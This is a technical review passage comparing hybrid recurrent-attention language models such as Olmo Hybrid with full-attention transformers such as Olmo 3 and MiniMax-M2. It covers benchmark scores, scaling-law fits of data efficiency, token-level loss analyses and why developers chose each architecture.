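By contrast, Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, describes the whole search for alternatives to full attention as "a race to save compute". Sun, who led the pretraining of MiniMax-M2, a transformer with 230 billion weights, suggests that hardly anyone would bother with the search if compute were unlimited. In Sun's view, a developer who wanted to reach the same quality with fewer training tokens would do better to look elsewhere, and the data, the optimizer, the supporting software and the quality of the evaluations matter more.

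The two views disagree about something measurable, which is whether a more expressive model learns more from the same text.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

The closest large-scale comparison is between Olmo Hybrid, which has 7.0 billion weights, and Olmo 3, a transformer with 6.8 billion. Both trained on about 6 trillion tokens, but Olmo Hybrid used a smoother learning-rate schedule and an improved data mix that the Olmo team had prepared for its 32-billion-weight transformer. Merrill and colleagues saw similar early trends with the old mix but did not repeat the full run with it.

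Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and matched Olmo 3's final MMLU score with 49% fewer. Since the two models train at about the same speed, the savings in compute are about as large. The table gives benchmark scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data.

| | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Olmo Hybrid, mid-trained |
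|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| LBPP (code) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| DM Math | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

After pretraining, the hybrid scored lower on code, general question answering, and LBPP and DM Math, two tests that the Olmo team had kept out of the development of Olmo 3. Mid-training closed or reversed these gaps.

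The hybrid's largest gains were on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. On code, it was behind after pretraining, 0.8 points ahead after mid-training and 1.5 points ahead in its final base version. This is odd if state tracking is the reason for the gains, because the theory's examples are programs that swap variables and look up list entries, so we would expect code to improve most.

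Other differences between models affect the scores more than expressive power does. The final base versions of Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 scored 55.1 and 54.6 on the same math tests, and 32.4 and 30.9 on the code tests. Qwen 3, a transformer of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 67.2 on math and 46.2 on code.

Olmo Hybrid has a clearer lead on long inputs. On RULER, Olmo 3 scores higher at 4,000 tokens, 95.8 to 92.8. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid leads 76.9 to 70.9 when both models extend their context with YaRN, which rescales the position encodings. The hybrid reaches 85.0 with DroPE, which removes those encodings. Merrill and colleagues think DroPE suits hybrids because the recurrent layers already track token order. But they report no DroPE result for Olmo 3, so only 6 points of the hybrid's 14-point lead come from a comparison using the same method.

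Even those 6 points do not show that recurrent layers recall better than full attention. The GDN layers replaced layers that attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and a recurrent state can carry at least some information from further back.

The hybrid's lead did not last through all of post-training. Merrill and colleagues applied much of Olmo 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid, starting with fine-tuning on long reasoning traces. After that stage, Olmo Hybrid scored 80.5 on MMLU against 74.9 for Olmo 3, but 66.2 against 69.6 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. After the last stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, Olmo Hybrid scored 10.1 on the AIME against 23.5 for Olmo 3.

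The team suspects that the data, which it had developed for the transformer, does not suit the hybrid. The software for running the hybrid also caused trouble. Scores fell steeply unless the team switched off a compilation step or stored the recurrent state with 32 bits per number, probably because small rounding differences build up from one update to the next. These results are therefore weak evidence about the architecture itself, which is unfortunate because long reasoning requires many correct updates in a row.

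### How much data the hybrid saves

A single pair of large models cannot separate the architecture from the schedule and the data mix. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained smaller models under matched conditions: a transformer, a pure GDN model and a hybrid, each in seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights. They measured the loss of each model after five amounts of text, from 10 to 160 tokens per weight. To the 35 measurements for each architecture they fitted the usual formula for scaling,

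L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. A smaller B means that the model needs less data to reach a given loss.

When the researchers fitted all five constants, the estimates were too uncertain to compare individually. They then fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture and fitted the other three constants. B was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (95% interval 88.7 to 102.0). The differences in A and E were too small to be conclusive.

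The exponent magnifies the modest gap in B. If E and A were equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same loss, since (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8. The same calculation gives about 1.1 with the two closest ends of the intervals and about 3 with the two furthest. So the hybrid very probably needs less data, but these fits are too imprecise to show how much less.

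The projections to larger models are less certain. Merrill and colleagues use the fits with free exponents to estimate that the hybrid needs 1.3 times fewer tokens at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. For a training run of 10^22 operations, they project that the hybrid's loss would be 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

When checked against the large models, the formula predicted a loss of 2.142 for Olmo Hybrid, whose measured loss was 2.136, and 2.05 for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, whose measured loss was 2.02. The error for Olmo 3, about 0.03, is roughly as large as the difference between the two 7-billion-weight models, which makes a projection to 70 billion weights hard to rely on.

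### From inexpressible tasks to a higher loss

To explain why the ability to track five cups would help a model learn from web text, Merrill and colleagues extend the quantization model, an explanation of scaling that Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. It treats language modeling as a long list of separate tasks, and each token depends on exactly one of them. Task k comes up with a probability proportional to 1/k^(a+1), so a few tasks are common and most are rare. A language model learns a task once it has trained on T tokens that depend on it, and its loss on such tokens then drops by a fixed amount.

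After D tokens of training, the model has had enough examples to learn roughly the first (D/T)^(1/(a+1)) tasks. The remaining tasks account for a share of tokens proportional to (T/D)^(a/(a+1)). Many sudden gains therefore add up to a loss that falls smoothly as a power of D.

Now suppose the architecture cannot express some fraction ε of the tasks. It may still handle the common cases of such a task by storing a large table of answers, but it has to see examples of every case, so it needs T′ tokens instead of T. The data coefficient becomes proportional to

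(1 − ε)·T^b + ε·T′^b, with b = a/(a+1).

A rough calculation suggests that a small difference in expressive power could produce the measured gap. With b = 0.22, a task that needs 1,000 times as many examples contributes about 4.6 times as much to B. If the hybrid could express every task and the transformer could express 96% of them, the transformer's B would be about 14% higher, close to the measured 13%.

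Under the theory, inexpressible tasks might also take up more weights, which should make A higher for the transformer, or the model might never fully learn them, which should make E higher too. The fits show no clear difference in A or E, so Merrill and colleagues conclude that the version in which only the data requirement changes fits best. In that version, the difference in loss shrinks toward zero as training data grows, although the transformer always needs the same multiple of the hybrid's data.

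The theory makes the thesis plausible but cannot confirm it. The result that more expressive power always lowers the loss follows almost directly from the assumption that tasks a model cannot express are harder to learn. Nobody has measured ε or T′, or identified the tasks in ordinary text that a hybrid can express and a transformer cannot. The formal limits on transformers also may not matter at real context lengths.

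Olmo Hybrid, like Olmo 3, also scored at chance on StateBench's lists of swaps. Training on 6 trillion tokens lowered its loss but apparently did not teach it to follow variables through swaps.

### Removing the negative eigenvalues

*Olmo Hybrid* also contains a more direct test. In the synthetic experiments, the small hybrid could not track long lists of swaps without negative eigenvalues. If the ability to track swaps helps with ordinary text, removing it should also raise the loss on that text.

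The table shows the average loss on math, code and question-answering tasks, in bits per byte of text (lower is better). Models in the same column differ somewhat in their exact number of weights.

| Model | 190 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.950 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| GDN, negative eigenvalues | 0.895 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| GDN, nonnegative eigenvalues | 0.893 | 0.720 | 0.674 |
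| Mamba-2 | 0.941 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Hybrid with GDN, negative eigenvalues | 0.891 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with GDN, nonnegative eigenvalues | 0.897 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.921 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

Negative eigenvalues made almost no difference. At the two largest sizes, both pure GDN and hybrid models did slightly better without them, and pure GDN did better without them at six of the seven sizes overall. Merrill and colleagues kept them in the 7-billion-parameter model for a slight edge in consistency, and they acknowledge that this result may contradict their theory.

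GDN with nonnegative eigenvalues might still be more expressive than a transformer, since nobody knows exactly what it can compute. The four levels of state tracking partly support this. With a fixed number of bits, such a GDN can handle every task that involves only overwriting, while a softmax transformer cannot. Overwriting is surely more common in text than swapping.

But Mamba can also overwrite, and Mamba-2 on its own did no better than the transformer at the larger sizes. The hybrid with Mamba-2 had a lower loss than the transformer at every size except 1 billion parameters, even though neither of its two kinds of layer can compute anything outside TC0, the transformer's own circuit class. At least part of the benefit of mixing layers must therefore come from something other than a larger circuit class.

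GDN beat Mamba-2 at every size, as the thesis predicts. But unlike Mamba-2, it can also erase one stored item without shrinking the rest, which could help it use limited memory better. Greater training stability is another possible explanation. During the large runs, Merrill and colleagues counted how often the size of the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) jumped at least six standard deviations away from its recent average. The frequency of these spikes kept growing for Olmo 3 and stayed low and flat for Olmo Hybrid.

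Mishra and colleagues' nonlinear layer provides some evidence that greater expressive power does help. Hybrids built with it had a perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than hybrids built with GDN, although their recurrent state was only a third as large. Memory therefore cannot explain the gain, but changes in how the network trains might, rather than greater expressive power.

### Which words the hybrid predicts better

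Average loss doesn't show which tokens account for an improvement. Li and Merrill therefore gave Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid the same texts and compared their losses token by token. The main analysis covered more than 62 million tokens of prose. They measured the difference in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss, where a difference of 0.04 means that the hybrid assigned the correct token about 4% more probability.

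The hybrid's advantage was 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 0.024 nats on function words, such as "the", "of" and "would". Part of this difference arises because content words are rarer and harder to predict. After Li and Merrill adjusted for difficulty, frequency, position and repetition, the difference shrank from 0.015 nats to about 0.003. The remaining difference was still statistically clear, but all the factors in their analysis together explained only 0.2% of the variation between individual tokens.

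The advantage nearly disappeared in repeated text. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, it was 0.0025 nats, less than a tenth of the average over all tokens. Attention already copies such passages well, so recurrence has little left to improve.

Similarly, the hybrid gained more on opening brackets than on closing ones in prose, Python, HTML and LaTeX. Li and Merrill then tested closing brackets separately, with 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler between the opening and closing brackets. The transformer had the lower loss at every distance tested.

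Two other controlled tests favored the hybrid. In one, a text introduces two people with different roles, and the model later has to choose the right pronoun for one of the roles. In the other, a text describes two people with different attributes, and the model later has to identify who has a particular one. The hybrid stayed above chance at all distances in the second test, while the transformer fell below chance at some.

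Li and Merrill connect these results to state tracking, but nothing in either test changes after it is introduced. The model only has to remember a pairing and retrieve it, which is recall, where attention has the advantage in theory. Bracket matching does not clearly fit either, since a recurrent model of constant size can match brackets when the nesting is shallow. Attention and recurrence seem to divide tasks differently in trained models than in the theorems.

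Their explanation for the content words has two parts. First, if a token can only be one of two words, a guess with equal probabilities already limits the loss to log 2, or 0.69 nats, so better information about the context can reduce the loss by at most that much. Nouns come from a vocabulary of many thousands, which leaves far more room for improvement. Second, they hypothesize that recurrent layers track who and what a text has mentioned, and that this narrows down the next noun. Li and Merrill say they do not know whether this is true.

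The same patterns appeared when they repeated the analysis on two NVIDIA models with about 8 billion weights each, a transformer and a hybrid of attention and Mamba-2. The hybrid's advantage was again larger on content words, and it fell from 0.025 nats on single repeated tokens to 0.0004 on repeated runs of sixteen tokens. The two models also differ in position encodings, normalization and other details, so this comparison is less controlled. Still, Mamba-2 adds no expressive power beyond TC0, so if it produces the same pattern as GDN, the ability to solve the S5 problem is unlikely to be the cause.

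Measuring loss separately on different kinds of tokens is useful even without an explanation for the differences, because they can cancel out in the average. A 1-billion-parameter transformer and a pure GDN model of the same size, both from the Olmo Hybrid project, had nearly the same average loss late in training. But the GDN model was better on content words that did not repeat earlier text, and 0.1 to 0.2 nats worse on repeated runs of five tokens.

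### What developers chose

Developers adopted hybrids well before this evidence existed. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H uses full attention in 8% of its layers, and its Nemotron 3 Nano does so in 15%. The other sequence-mixing layers in both models use Mamba-2. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses Kimi Delta Attention in three quarters of its layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use GDN. Training runs for these models used as many as 36 trillion tokens.

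Their stated reasons mostly concern efficiency. The Qwen team announced Qwen3-Next under the title "Towards ultimate training & inference efficiency", and NVIDIA calls both Nemotron models efficient in the titles of its reports. Kimi Linear's report is an exception, since its title describes the architecture as both expressive and efficient. Research on hybrids often emphasizes efficiency too. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), for example, explains the mixture as a way to keep long-context retrieval while making inference more efficient, and its explanation does not mention expressive power.

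The designs also suggest that developers did not choose recurrence mainly for state tracking. Mamba-2 cannot solve the S5 problem unless TC0 equals NC1, and Qwen and Kimi kept nonnegative eigenvalues although the extended range would have improved state tracking without extra computation.

Recurrent layers reduce the number of GPUs needed because they store so little. Merrill and colleagues calculated how many GPUs it would take to generate 1,024 answers at once during the reinforcement-learning stage of training. With contexts of 32,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid would need 64 GPUs, compared with 96 for Olmo 3.

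Recurrence is only one way to process long contexts more efficiently. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, observes that many recent models do so by mixing full attention with either sliding-window or linear-attention layers. A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens and does not add to a transformer's expressive power. Xiaomi combined sliding-window layers with full attention in MiMo-V2-Flash. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that this combination matched or surpassed full attention once each layer could also learn to attend to nothing.

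*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in pretrained transformers. Earlier researchers had converted such models to linear attention and trained them further, sometimes on billions of tokens. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues instead restricted each layer to the first 4 tokens and the 60 most recent ones, without further training. Averaged over the models they tested, this kept 93% of the original MMLU score and 99% of the average over six standard benchmarks. Only one of the twelve conversion methods did slightly better on that average, and none did better on MMLU.

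The comparison leaves out hybrids with full-attention layers and models that used linear attention from the start, so it is not evidence against Olmo Hybrid. But it does show that the standard benchmarks depend little on context. Although information can still pass from window to window through the layers, a model whose window barely reached past the current sentence at each step scored almost as well as before. These benchmarks can therefore hardly test whether a model tracks state or recalls distant items. On grade-school math problems, where the model writes out its reasoning, the same small window reduced the score of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 75.6% to zero.

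### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax moved furthest back toward full attention. Its MiniMax-Text-01 mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. MiniMax-M1 kept Lightning Attention, but the M2 series uses full attention in all 62 layers. When LMSYS (2025) announced support for M2 in the serving software SGLang, it invited MiniMax to explain the change.

According to Sun, while MiniMax was developing Text-01, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on MMLU, two other reasoning and math benchmarks, and LongBench. At a larger scale, it showed "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", in which a model must combine several pieces of information in sequence. The team built a substitute measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until the gap seemed to close. But Sun did not know whether the measure would still be reliable at the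 next scale, or which other weaknesses it missed.

The second problem was software and hardware. In theory, linear attention takes less computation than full attention from a few thousand tokens onward, but many linear models spend much of their time moving data to and from memory, even in training. They are also more sensitive to low-precision numbers, which matches the rounding trouble Merrill and colleagues had. And they need new versions of standard serving techniques, such as reusing the stored beginning of a conversation. Sun expected all of these problems to be solvable.

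*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report, states that the team found "no variant that reliably matches full attention quality" in production. Its detailed figures are for sliding windows, which MiniMax also tried, not for recurrent layers. With sliding windows, the model's score on one RULER task fell from 90 to 72 at 128,000 tokens, but its scores on MMLU and on the same task at 32,000 tokens did not fall. Sun believes that attention heads for retrieval form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. MiniMax switched to sliding windows only after that stage, which may be why its experience differs from Xiaomi's.

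Failures at multi-hop reasoning are consistent with the theorem on chains of lookups, but that theorem does not apply at realistic sizes, so the match may be a coincidence. MiniMax's experience is also a poor test of the expressivity thesis, because linear attention adds no power beyond TC0. The company's models lost some recall without gaining any ability to track state. MiniMax's reports do not show whether GDN layers would have performed better at that scale.

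In its next series, M3, MiniMax again replaced full attention, this time with sparse rather than linear attention. Each token in M3 attends only to selected parts of the context. MiniMax reports that, with a context of a million tokens, M3 processes input 9 times as fast as M2, generates output 15 times as fast and uses a twentieth of the computation per token. Sparse attention saves compute, as Sun had wanted, but M3 has the same limit on state tracking as any other fixed-depth transformer.
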